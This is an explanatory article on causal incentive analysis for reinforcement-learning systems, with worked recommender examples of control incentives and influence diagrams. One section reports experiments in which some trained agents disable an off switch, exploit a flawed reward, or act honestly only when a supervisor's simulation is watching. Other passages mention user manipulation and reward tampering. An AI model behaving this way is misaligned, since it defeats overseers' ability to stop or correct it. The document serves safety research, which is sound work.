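# Causal incentive analysis for reinforcement-learning systems: control incentives, side effects and the limits of certification

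## Causal models of an agent and its objective

Causal incentive analysis identifies which parts of an AI system's surroundings the system could gain by influencing. An analyst draws a diagram whose nodes are the system's decisions, the things those decisions affect and the quantity that training rewards, with arrows from causes to their effects. The analyst then works out how the best-scoring policies would behave. A policy is the rule that maps what the system (the "agent") observes to what it does. A group around Tom Everitt at DeepMind and Ryan Carey at Oxford has developed most of the method since 2019, mainly with safety in mind. Standard cases include a recommender that shifts its users' opinions to get more clicks and an agent that tampers with its own reward.

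The method distinguishes influence that serves the agent's objective from influence that is only a by-product of pursuing it. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive on a variable when its effect on that variable changes how well its best policies score. It has an impact incentive when those policies move the variable by more than a set amount, whether as a means or as a by-product. An agent can therefore change a user's opinions without having a control incentive on them, which limits how much the absence of a control incentive can reassure a designer. Both definitions need a causal model to be exact, because a phrase like "the effect of posts on clicks that runs through opinion" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how posts, opinions and clicks affect one another.

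### A recommender with three variables

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that picks posts for a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by using polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. The paper's diagram has separate nodes for the user's original opinions and for the system's model of them. A smaller version with made-up numbers leaves out both nodes and is easy to compute by hand.

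The recommender shows calm posts ($D=0$) or polarising posts ($D=1$). Afterwards the user's opinion is moderate ($O=0$) or extreme ($O=1$). Users differ in how easily posts sway them, and a noise term $N$ stands for that difference: it takes each whole number from 1 to 10 with equal chance. After calm posts the opinion becomes extreme if $N$ is at most 1, and after polarising posts if $N$ is at most 8, so the chance of an extreme opinion is 0.1 in one case and 0.8 in the other. The expected number of clicks, given the posts and the opinion, is

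$$U = 2 + D + 3\cdot O.$$

Every user clicks twice by default. Polarising posts add one click whatever the user's opinion, and an extreme opinion adds three more. Polarising posts therefore raise clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinion.

### Functions, noise and interventions

A structural causal model, a formalism developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents all the randomness in a system with noise variables and everything else with deterministic functions. Everitt and colleagues adopt a definition in which the model is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, V, F, P \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables the model explains, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains a noise variable for each of them. $F$ contains a function for each variable in $V$ that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise variable. $P$ is a probability distribution over the noise variables,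 which are independent of one another. The causal relationships must not form cycles. Given values for the noise variables, applying the functions in causal order determines every variable in $V$, so $P$ also determines a probability distribution over $V$.

In the recommender, the function for opinion is the rule with thresholds 1 and 8, and the function for clicks is the formula above, which needs no noise of its own because it already averages over the accidents of individual clicks. The posts need a function too. For the moment, let a coin flip choose them. Users then fall into three groups:

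| Noise term $N$ | Share of users | Opinion after calm posts | Opinion after polarising posts | Clicks after calm posts | Clicks after polarising posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | extreme | extreme | 5 | 6 |
| 2 to 8 | 70% | moderate | extreme | 2 | 6 |
| 9 or 10 | 20% | moderate | moderate | 2 | 3 |

An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. A "soft" intervention replaces the function for $X$ with a different function instead of a constant. The potential response $W_x$ is the value that another variable $W$ takes in the altered model. The table has columns for $O_0$, the opinion a user would hold after calm posts, and $O_1$, the opinion the user would hold after polarising ones.

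Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Carey's (2024) Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with a garden whose sprinkler runs half the time. Seeing healthy grass raises the probability that the sprinkler is on to 90%, but laying healthy turf by hand leaves it at 50%. Switching the sprinkler on does produce healthy grass 90% of the time. Data on how often the running sprinkler and healthy grass occur together fit a causal arrow in either direction equally well, so the direction has to come from an experiment or from what people already know about gardens.

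Dawid (2024) argues in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that a graph and a causal system are different kinds of mathematical object, and that whoever draws the graph must supply the rule that connects them. Many graphs in statistics record only which variables are independent of which, and it is easy to misread their arrows as causes. In a structural causal model, the rule is explicit. An arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ when the function for $Y$ takes $X$ as an input, and interventions work by replacing functions.

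### Nested counterfactuals

Interventions of this kind change the posts, and the change spreads along every causal path at once. Isolating a single path requires a nested counterfactual, which places one hypothetical inside another.

The recommender has shown polarising posts to a user with $N=5$. The user's opinion is extreme and the expected clicks are 6. With calm posts, the opinion would have stayed moderate and the expected clicks would have been 2. If the user saw the polarising posts but held the opinion that calm posts would have produced, the opinion term would be zero and the extra click for polarising content would remain, so the expected clicks would be $2+1+0=3$.

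That last figure is a nested counterfactual, written $U_{O_0}$. Its definition takes two steps. For a given setting $\varepsilon$ of all the noise, first compute the opinion $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$ that would follow from posts $d$. Then set opinion to $o$ by intervention, leave the posts as they actually are, and read off the clicks:

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) := U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon).$$

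The hypothetical posts $d$ thus affect the clicks only through the opinion. Robins and Greenland described this construction in 1992, before it was applied to AI systems. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) used it to define the natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels through an intermediate variable. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it in a medical setting, where it represents the outcome for a patient who receives a treatment while an intermediate variable stays at the value it would have had without the treatment.

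No patient or user ever experiences that combination. The user with $N=5$ sees either calm posts or polarising ones, and $U_{O_0}$ mixes the two cases. Carey calls such quantities cross-world because they involve contradictory interventions on the same variable. In general, experiments can identify them only under assumptions that no experiment could test.

A rival model of the recommender illustrates the difficulty. It differs from the original only in that calm posts produce an extreme opinion when $N$ equals 10 instead of 1. The probability of an extreme opinion is still 0.1 with calm posts and 0.8 with polarising ones, so a randomised trial would return the same results under either model. But the models differ about individuals. In the original, 70% of all users would become extreme with polarising posts but stay moderate with calm ones, and no users would do the reverse. In the rival,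 those figures are 80% and 10%. Dawid regards this as a serious weakness of structural models, because there is always more than one combination of noise term and function that reproduces a given distribution. He prefers graphs that have no noise terms and use extra nodes to mark whether a variable arose naturally or by intervention.

Despite the objection, some averages of nested counterfactuals are not arbitrary. If the noise terms are independent, the average natural indirect effect can be calculated from ordinary distributions, and *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) gives the formula. The result then depends on the independence assumption, which is itself a claim about how different hypothetical worlds are related.

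### From decision aids to predictions about trained systems

The nodes that represent an agent's choices and goals come from decision analysis, a field that helps people choose under uncertainty. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the influence diagram to the mid-1970s, when it replaced awkward decision trees. Their earlier paper *Influence Diagrams*, republished in a journal in 2005, presents it as a description that computers can process and lay people can read. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, for example, Shachter draws one for a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis, who must weigh a risky brain biopsy against treatment without it. According to Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, decision analysts avoided the word "cause" for over a decade, largely because nobody had given them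 a precise definition. Heckerman and Shachter offered one and coined the term "causal influence diagram". In 2002 Dawid added functions and noise, in what he called a functional influence diagram. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reversed the diagram's use. They took the objective as given and inferred what a system that optimises it would have reason to observe or influence. In 2021 Everitt, Carey and colleagues extended this work by building on Dawid's model, using its functions to define incentives through nested counterfactuals.

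Heckerman and Shachter use a bet on a fair coin to show why the word "causal" is needed. For any particular toss, changing the bet from heads to tails changes whether the person wins. But the chance of winning is one half either way, so a diagram that records only probabilities and leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Their remedy guarantees causal meaning only downstream of a decision. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow between variables to be causal, because some of their questions concern causes upstream of the decision, such as whether changing a person's race would change what a system decides about them.

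### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three types of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, are the variables the agent sets. Utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds, are real-valued quantities whose sum the agent is assumed to maximise. Structure nodes, called chance nodes in older papers, represent the rest of the world. An arrow into a structure or utility node marks a direct cause. An arrow from a variable into a decision node is an information link, which means the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows in the 2021 definition, but the 2019 paper allowed such arrows because banning them made some problems awkward to draw.

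In the recommender, posts are the decision, opinion is a structure node and clicks are the utility. Arrows run from posts to opinion, from opinion to clicks, and from posts directly to clicks. No arrow runs into the posts, so this recommender chooses them without knowing which of the three groups a user belongs to. The diagram contains none of the numbers, so it would look the same if the thresholds were 3 and 4, or if extreme users clicked less. Any conclusion that follows from the diagram alone holds for all of those models.

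A structural causal influence model consists of the diagram, the noise variables with their independent distributions, and a function for every variable except the decisions. A policy $\pi$ supplies the missing function for each decision. This function takes the decision's observed inputs, plus its own noise term in case the agent randomises, and returns a decision. The coin flip that chose the posts earlier was one such policy. Once a policy is given, every variable has a function, so the result is an ordinary structural causal model, written $M_\pi$, in which interventions, potential responses and nested counterfactuals are defined as above.

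Each policy yields an expected utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$. For a recommender that always shows calm posts, the opinion is extreme with chance 0.1, so

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = 2 + 0 + 3 \times 0.1 = 2.3 \text{ clicks.}$$

For one that always shows polarising posts, the chance is 0.8, and

$$\mathbb{E}[U] = 2 + 1 + 3 \times 0.8 = 5.4 \text{ clicks.}$$

The table of user groups gives the same answers. Without polarising posts, 10% of users make 5 clicks and 90% make 2, for an average of 2.3. With polarising posts, 80% make 6 clicks and 20% make 3, for an average of 5.4. A policy that shows polarising posts with probability $p$ therefore averages $2.3 + 3.1p$ clicks, which is largest at $p=1$.

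An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest possible expected utility. This model has exactly one, and it always polarises. Larger models often have several optimal policies, which may affect the world in different ways. A model is therefore defined as having an incentive of a given kind only if every optimal policy shows the relevant behaviour.

These concepts predict a real system's behaviour better the closer training gets to the optimum of the objective in the diagram. Carey thinks they suit AI systems better than people, since designers train AI systems on objectives they have written down, whereas a utility function only loosely approximates what motivates a person. A trained recommender may still fall short of the optimum. If it never tried polarising posts during training, it could settle on calm ones and stay at 2.3 clicks, and the analysis of optimal policies would describe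 it badly. The core definitions also assume a single decision, but an analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision even when the agent acts thousands of times.

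## Drawing the diagram for a reinforcement-learning system

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's policy to earn more reward. A recommender trained this way picks posts for the same users day after day, so the diagram with a single choice of posts leaves out a good deal. To draw a fuller diagram, an analyst must decide which variables to include, what counts as the decision and the utility, and whether the diagram describes the training process or the trained system. Each choice can change which variables have a control incentive.

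*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three ways to specify a causal diagram: use a template that fits a family of problems, rely on prior knowledge, or run an algorithm that learns the structure. The standard template in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process.

### A two-step Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t]$.

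To turn this into a causal influence diagram, the analyst unrolls it by drawing a separate copy of each variable for each time step. A diagram of two time steps has six nodes. The actions $A_0$ and $A_1$ are decision nodes, the rewards $R_0$ and $R_1$ are utility nodes, and the states $S_0$ and $S_1$ are structure nodes.

| Arrows | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| $S_0 \to A_0$ and $S_1 \to A_1$ | The agent sees the current state before it acts |
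| $S_0 \to R_0$, $A_0 \to R_0$, $S_1 \to R_1$ and $A_1 \to R_1$ | Each reward depends on that step's state and action |
| $S_0 \to S_1$ and $A_0 \to S_1$ | The first state and action determine the next state, up to noise |

In the recommender, the state is the user's opinion at the start of each day, and every user starts out moderate, so $S_0=0$. Each day's expected clicks are $2 + A_t + 3 S_t$. This is the earlier formula, except that an opinion formed today affects tomorrow's clicks. Polarising posts on the first day still make the opinion extreme with probability 0.8, and calm posts with probability 0.1. There is no discounting.

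On the second day the best choice is always to polarise, since that adds a click and no later day follows. The totals then depend on the first day's posts:

$$\text{calm: } 2 + (3 + 0.3) = 5.3, \qquad \text{polarising: } 3 + (3 + 2.4) = 8.4.$$

One click of the 3.1-click difference comes on the first day, and the other 2.1 come on the second, through the change in the user's opinion. If the user saw polarising posts on the first day but kept the opinion that calm posts would have produced, the total would be 6.3 clicks. So the first day's decision has a control incentive on $S_1$.

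### Choosing the variables

The template leaves open what a "state" should contain. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers some rules of thumb. The variables should cover the parts of the environment that matter, either as means of influence or for their own sake. The analyst must know how to measure each variable and set it by intervention. Each variable's possible values must cover every outcome without overlapping, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another by definition.

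A user's opinion is hard to use as a variable by these standards. A platform records clicks, and although a survey could measure opinions, it is much less clear what it would mean to set a user's opinion while leaving the posts unchanged. Replacing opinion with the number of clicks on extreme articles would create a different problem, because that number is not logically independent of the total number of clicks. Six clicks on extreme articles, for example, would rule out a total of five.

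If we leave opinion out, the diagram has an arrow straight from $A_0$ to $R_1$. It is coarser but still accurate. The 2.1 clicks that came through opinion now appear as a delayed direct effect of the posts, and the diagram can't show whether the system has an incentive to change opinions.

### One action or the whole policy

An analyst can fit the two-step diagram to the single-decision definitions by studying one action while holding the agent's behaviour at the other step fixed, or by treating the whole policy as the decision. Langlois and Everitt (2021) treat the policy as the decision in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Their diagram has a single decision node $\Pi$ for the policy, with an arrow to the action at each step, and the actions become ordinary structure nodes.

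Whether there is a control incentive on the user's second-day opinion depends on this choice. The opinion is already fixed when the recommender picks $A_1$, so $A_1$ has no control incentive on it. The decision $A_0$ has one, and so does the policy as a whole, through the path $\Pi \to A_0 \to S_1 \to R_1$. A designer who checked only the last action would miss this incentive. In longer problems, the incentives at one decision can also depend on what the agent does at the others.

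Kenton and colleagues think that drawing the policy as an ordinary node has caused confusion. An arrow into a decision is normally an information link, but an arrow into a policy node may mean only that training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

### Reward, horizon and the Q-learner

The utility depends on both the reward function and which future rewards count toward each action, and designers choose both. Suppose they train the recommender so that each day's posts get credit only for that day's clicks. The utility for $A_0$ is then $R_0$ alone. Opinion on the second day has no effect on $R_0$, so the control incentive disappears.

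*MONA* (2025) describes a training method built on this idea. The method optimises each action for its immediate reward plus an approval score that reflects the action's expected long-run consequences. One of the paper's theorems uses influence diagrams to compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from the current step onwards, whereas a MONA agent has one only on the current step's state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading a human rater whose approval it needs.

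However, a short horizon does not protect the recommender's users. Polarising posts get three clicks on the first day and calm posts get two, so the short-horizon recommender also polarises users, and 80% of them end up with extreme opinions, as before. In this example, a short horizon would protect users only if polarising posts got fewer clicks than calm ones on the day they appeared.

In a stranger case, which Carey credits to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, only the description changes, while the designers, the code and the behaviour stay the same. The example concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total reward to expect from each action in each state and favours the action with the highest estimate. The table of estimates is called the Q-function. In a one-step problem, the agent sees a state $S$ and chooses an action $D$, which affects the next state $S'$ and,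 through it, the reward $R$.

In one diagram, the Q-learner as a whole chooses $D$ to maximise $R$. The path $D \to S' \to R$ then gives it a control incentive on the next state. In the other diagram, the agent is the routine inside the Q-learner that looks up

$$q(s,d) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,d]$$

and returns the action with the largest value. Its utility is the estimate $\hat{R}$, which depends only on $S$ and $D$. The decision still affects $S'$, but $S'$ has no effect on $\hat{R}$, so there is no control incentive and the change in the next state counts as a side effect.

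The second diagram leaves out how training shaped the recommender's choices. After training, the recommender's table lists 5.3 clicks for showing a moderate user calm posts on the first day and 8.4 for polarising ones. Picking the larger number involves no fact about anyone's opinion. Yet 2.1 clicks of the 3.1-click gap are there only because users became extreme during training and then clicked more. As Carey points out, any harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective whichever diagram we use.

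Kenton and colleagues discuss a system with two components, a critic that estimates rewards and an actor that follows the critic's advice. If the critic is the only agent in the diagram, there is no control incentive on the state or the reward. They regard that diagram as a mistake and draw one with two agents, each with its own utility. Diagrams with several agents go back to Koller and Milch. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes their work as the first synthesis of Pearl's approach to causation with game theory. The single-agent definition of a control incentive does not apply to the two-agent diagram, but a coarser diagram that omits the critic has a single agent with a control incentive on both state and reward, as one would expect. Carey doubts that this fully solves the problem, because the answer still depends on which parts of the system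 the analyst treats as physical variables and which as the mechanisms that govern them.

### When something changes the agent's actions

For the Q-learner, the diagram of what the algorithm optimises differs from the diagram of the environment. Langlois and Everitt study this gap for systems whose chosen actions do not always take effect, for example because an overseer blocks a dangerous move or a worn motor fails. Their "modified-action Markov decision process" adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. This function can depend on the entire policy, so it also covers a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

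An agent could respond to such modifications by moving to states where they constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch. It could also shape the policy itself so as not to trigger them. Whether it learns to do either depends on the training algorithm. Q-learning seeks a solution to

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The function $P_A$ does not appear here. The maximum on the right assumes the agent can carry out its best action at the next step. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solutions are exactly the optimal policies for a world without modifications, even though the training data come from a world with modifications.

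They compared Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa and with evolution strategies. Sarsa resembles Q-learning but uses the value of a particular next action instead of the highest value of any next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose, and empirical Sarsa uses the one that the system actually executed. Evolution strategies try variations on a policy and favour those that earn more reward, whatever the reason.

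In the Simulation-Oversight test environment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3, if the policy exploits the flaw. In the Off-Switch environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables the switch. In Whisky-Gold, drinking a bottle of whisky earns the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random.

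| Algorithm | Simulation-Oversight | Off-Switch | Whisky-Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Picks the real task, exploits in both, gets caught | Leaves the switch on | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Picks the real task, exploits in both, gets caught | Leaves the switch on | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Picks the simulated task and exploits it | Disables the switch | Avoids the whisky |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly in simulation, exploits in reality | Disables the switch | Avoids the whisky |

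All 100 training runs in Simulation-Oversight produced the policies in the table. The environment sends the agent to the task it did not choose 10% of the time, so evolution strategies average about 2.7 points per episode, empirical Sarsa 0.6, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa −2.6. Langlois and Everitt still consider the two lowest scorers arguably the most preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the overseer.

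Ignoring modifications has a drawback too, since the algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky. Langlois and Everitt note that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if the designer recorded the action the agent intended and treated the drunken stumble as part of the environment's response. What the agent learns therefore depends on how the designer models the stumble, even though the physical event is the same.

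### Incentives that an outer training loop brings out

Training often has more than one layer. An inner algorithm updates each model, while an outer procedure compares models, adjusts their settings and discards the poor ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the outer procedure can lead models to act on an incentive that the inner algorithm ignores.

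Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by driving away unpredictable users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. They call a present incentive "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and "hidden" if the learner would not. They observe that the 2019 work by Everitt and colleagues identifies which incentives are present, and that a learner may not act on them.

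One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. They set the discount factor to zero, so that only the present reward should count and the agent should defect. With an ordinary inner algorithm, it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward and the discount factor had not changed. They got a similar result in a supervised-learning test where a bad prediction of one quantity made another quantity easier to predict at the next step.

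The inner learner and the outer loop need different diagrams. The inner learner's utility is the present reward, which the current action cannot improve by changing the next state. The outer loop selects learners based on rewards that their earlier actions helped to produce. An engineer who adds automatic tuning to a system may therefore make its old incentive diagram out of date without changing the reward function.

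Even without an outer loop, a zero discount factor did not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In three of five runs, plain Q-learning kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. When an agent usually repeats its last move, its cooperative moves mostly follow earlier cooperative moves, so it credits the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Some drift was built into the simulation, and population-based training caused more of it than ordinary training at the same accuracy only when accuracy was above 60%. They tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none could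 benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news simulation. They add that hiding an incentive does not prohibit a behaviour, which may still occur incidentally.

### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

Drawing the diagram depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Kenton and colleagues propose a test for which parts of a system are decisions and which are utilities. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process that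 produced it is.

As a test case, suppose an experimenter swaps the effects of the two kinds of post in the one-step recommender, so that calm posts make 80% of users extreme and polarising posts make 10% extreme. Calm posts now average $2 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.4$ clicks and polarising posts $3 + 3 \times 0.1 = 3.3$. A retrained recommender would switch to calm posts, but a frozen one would keep showing polarising posts.

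Next, the experimenter stops opinion from affecting clicks and repeats the swap. Polarising posts now win by one click with or without the swap, so the policy does not change, which indicates that opinion mattered only as a means to clicks. By contrast, if extreme users clicked three times less than moderate ones instead of three times more, calm posts would win by 1.7 clicks to 0.6. The policy would then change even though clicks affect nothing else in the diagram, so clicks are a utility.

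Kenton and colleagues give every variable a companion "mechanism" variable, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is its policy. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records which others respond. If mechanism $\tilde{V}$ still responds to mechanism $\tilde{W}$ after the experimenter cuts $W$ off from its effects, but stops responding once $V$ is cut off from its own effects, the algorithm labels $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. They prove that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions.

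The assumptions are demanding. Agents must respond optimally to every change and break ties consistently. The experimenter must be able to impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes, and the agents must be able to adapt to it. For a trained system, that means retraining after every change, which is feasible in a simulation but not with real users, since nobody can reverse the effect of polarising posts on their opinions. Each decision and each utility must also belong to only one agent. When a human and a robot share a utility, the algorithm wrongly merges them into one agent.

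The analyst also has to choose the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the method's labels make sense only relative to that choice. If the analyst omitted clicks from the recommender example, the algorithm would label opinion a utility.

Adding mechanisms to a diagram can also show differences that an ordinary diagram omits. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and their diagram showed no control incentive on the user's later opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this result depends on where the model comes from. If designers fit it to past clicks, a change in how posts shift opinions would change the model's predictions and therefore the policy that training produces. They conclude that analysts can rely on an ordinary diagram only when no mechanism other than a decision's responds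 to another mechanism, which limits any safety claim based on the diagram alone.

### Automating the drawing

Language models can now draw influence diagrams. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a model build a diagram of its task with PyCID, a software library for influence diagrams. The model then read a text version of the diagram before each action and revised the diagram as it learned more. On a benchmark of 4,050 risky coding tasks, an agent based on GPT-4o refused 18% of the time with a basic prompt, 31% with a safety prompt and 47% with the diagram.

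Software checked each diagram for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. A diagram with a missing or reversed arrow could pass that check, and could still raise the refusal rate if it made the model more cautious. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that AI agents can help people understand their data, choose a discovery algorithm and interpret its output, but that an agent's suggestion should not directly become an arrow in the graph. By that standard, the diagrams from Hahm and colleagues are useful prompts but not evidence about what an agent has an incentive to do.

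*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) automates a different step, adding the value nodes. Given a causal graph and a list of the variables that have value in their own right, the algorithm adds a value node for each listed variable, with arrows from that variable and its immediate effects. In the recommender, listing only clicks produces one value node, with an arrow from clicks. Listing opinion as well produces a second, with arrows from opinion and clicks, and the diagram now describes an agent that may care about opinions for their own sake. The method requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two of its variables.

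Vassend's principle is about what a decision-maker should value given the causal facts. For a trained system, the list has to reflect what the whole training procedure selects for, including any outer loop, and the environment's causal graph does not contain that information.

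## Testing for a control incentive

After drawing the diagram, an analyst can ask which variables the agent gains by influencing. To test a variable, the analyst takes an optimal policy, undoes its effect on that variable and leaves everything else as it was. If expected utility changes, the variable is a candidate for a control incentive.

In the one-step recommender, the only optimal policy always shows polarising posts and averages 5.4 clicks. We can undo its effect on opinion by giving every user the opinion that calm posts would have produced, while still showing polarising posts.

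| Noise term $N$ | Share of users | Clicks after polarising posts | Clicks after polarising posts, with the opinion from calm posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 2 to 8 | 70% | 6 | 3 |
| 9 or 10 | 20% | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 5.4 | 3.3 |

Polarising posts get 3.1 more clicks than the other kind. Of these, 2.1 come through opinion, because the posts create an extreme opinion in 70% of users and each extreme opinion adds three clicks. The posts get the remaining click directly.

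### The definition

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, spelled out the condition in full. There is a control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is a decision context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ with positive probability and an alternative decision $d$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D].$$

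The decision context is whatever the agent observes before it acts. The one-step recommender observes nothing, so its context is empty. $U$ is the total utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the nested counterfactual in which $X$ takes the value it would have had under decision $d$. The condition holds if the two sides differ for at least one $d$. Both sides equal 5.4 when $d$ is polarising posts, but the left side is 3.3 when $d$ is calm posts, so the condition holds.

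Everitt and colleagues define the incentive at one particular decision context and leave the choice of $d$ implicit. In a later post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more memorable reading, in which the agent has two imaginary copies of its decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. There is a control incentive on $X$ if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

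### What an agent would like to control but cannot

Decision analysts have an older concept, value of control, which ignores what the agent is able to do. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by choosing how that variable behaves:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

Here $g^X$ is a soft intervention that keeps the inputs to $X$ the same. If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would make every user's opinion extreme and average 6 clicks. The value of control over opinion is therefore 0.6 clicks.

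Suppose the analyst draws users' susceptibility, the noise term $N$, as a separate node. Setting it to 5 for everyone would also bring the average to 6 clicks, so susceptibility has the same value of control. But no post changes how susceptible a user is, so there is no control incentive on it.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour, because a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to bring it about. They introduced "control incentive" for variables that the agent can influence to some effect. A year later, Everitt and colleagues renamed it "instrumental control incentive", because the agent's control of the variable is a tool for getting utility. The new name also links the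 concept to "instrumental goals" in AI safety, which an agent pursues as means to something else, and makes clear that side effects do not count.

An agent can have a control incentive even when value of control is zero, so a control incentive is not simply value of control plus ability. Value of control measures what the agent could gain from more power over a variable, whereas a control incentive concerns the influence it already has. Suppose posts fully determined opinion, so that every user became extreme after polarising posts and stayed moderate after calm ones. The recommender would already average 6 clicks and could gain nothing from setting opinions directly, so value of control would be zero. It would still have a control incentive, because it would lose 3 clicks if the effect of its posts on opinion were undone.

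### The graphical criterion and its proof

An analyst often knows which variables affect which, but not by how much. That is enough to apply the graphical criterion, which uses only the diagram's arrows. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision $D$ permits a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ to a utility node that passes through $X$. $X$ may also be the last node on the path, so clicks can meet the criterion too.

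The proof that the criterion is sound starts from a diagram with no such path, so at least one half of the path must be missing.

1. If no directed path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision never changes $X$. So $X_d$ equals $X$ for every setting of the noise, and replacing one with the other leaves utility unchanged.
2. If no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ never changes utility. It doesn't matter what value $X_d$ takes.
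3. In both cases $U_{X_d} = U$ for every setting of the noise, so the two expectations in the definition are equal and there is no control incentive.

This argument does not require the policy to be optimal. If the path is missing, even a badly trained agent cannot affect its utility through $X$.

To prove completeness, take any diagram that does contain the path. It is enough to find one set of functions that produces the incentive.

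1. Let the decision be 0 or 1. Let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set every variable off the path to 0.
2. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1.
3. Had the agent chosen 0, $X$ would have been 0. Put that value in place of the actual one, and the variables after $X$ copy it along to the utility, which falls to 0.
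4. Since 0 differs from 1, this model has a control incentive on $X$.

No test that uses only the arrows could therefore rule out more variables without sometimes being wrong.

The criterion for value of control is more permissive. It requires a path from $X$ to utility but doesn't require one from the decision to $X$. The analyst must first delete information links that an optimal agent can ignore. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a man who looks at the weather forecast and notices whether his newspaper has arrived before he decides whether to water his lawn. He would value control over the weather but not over the newspaper, even though an arrow runs from the newspaper to his decision, because he learns nothing useful about the grass from it.

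### What the test leaves open

The criterion is conclusive only when the path is missing. When the path exists, we learn only that some model with those arrows has the incentive. Carey notes that nobody has established how often the incentive is present in such cases, and suggests it might be possible to prove that it almost always is.

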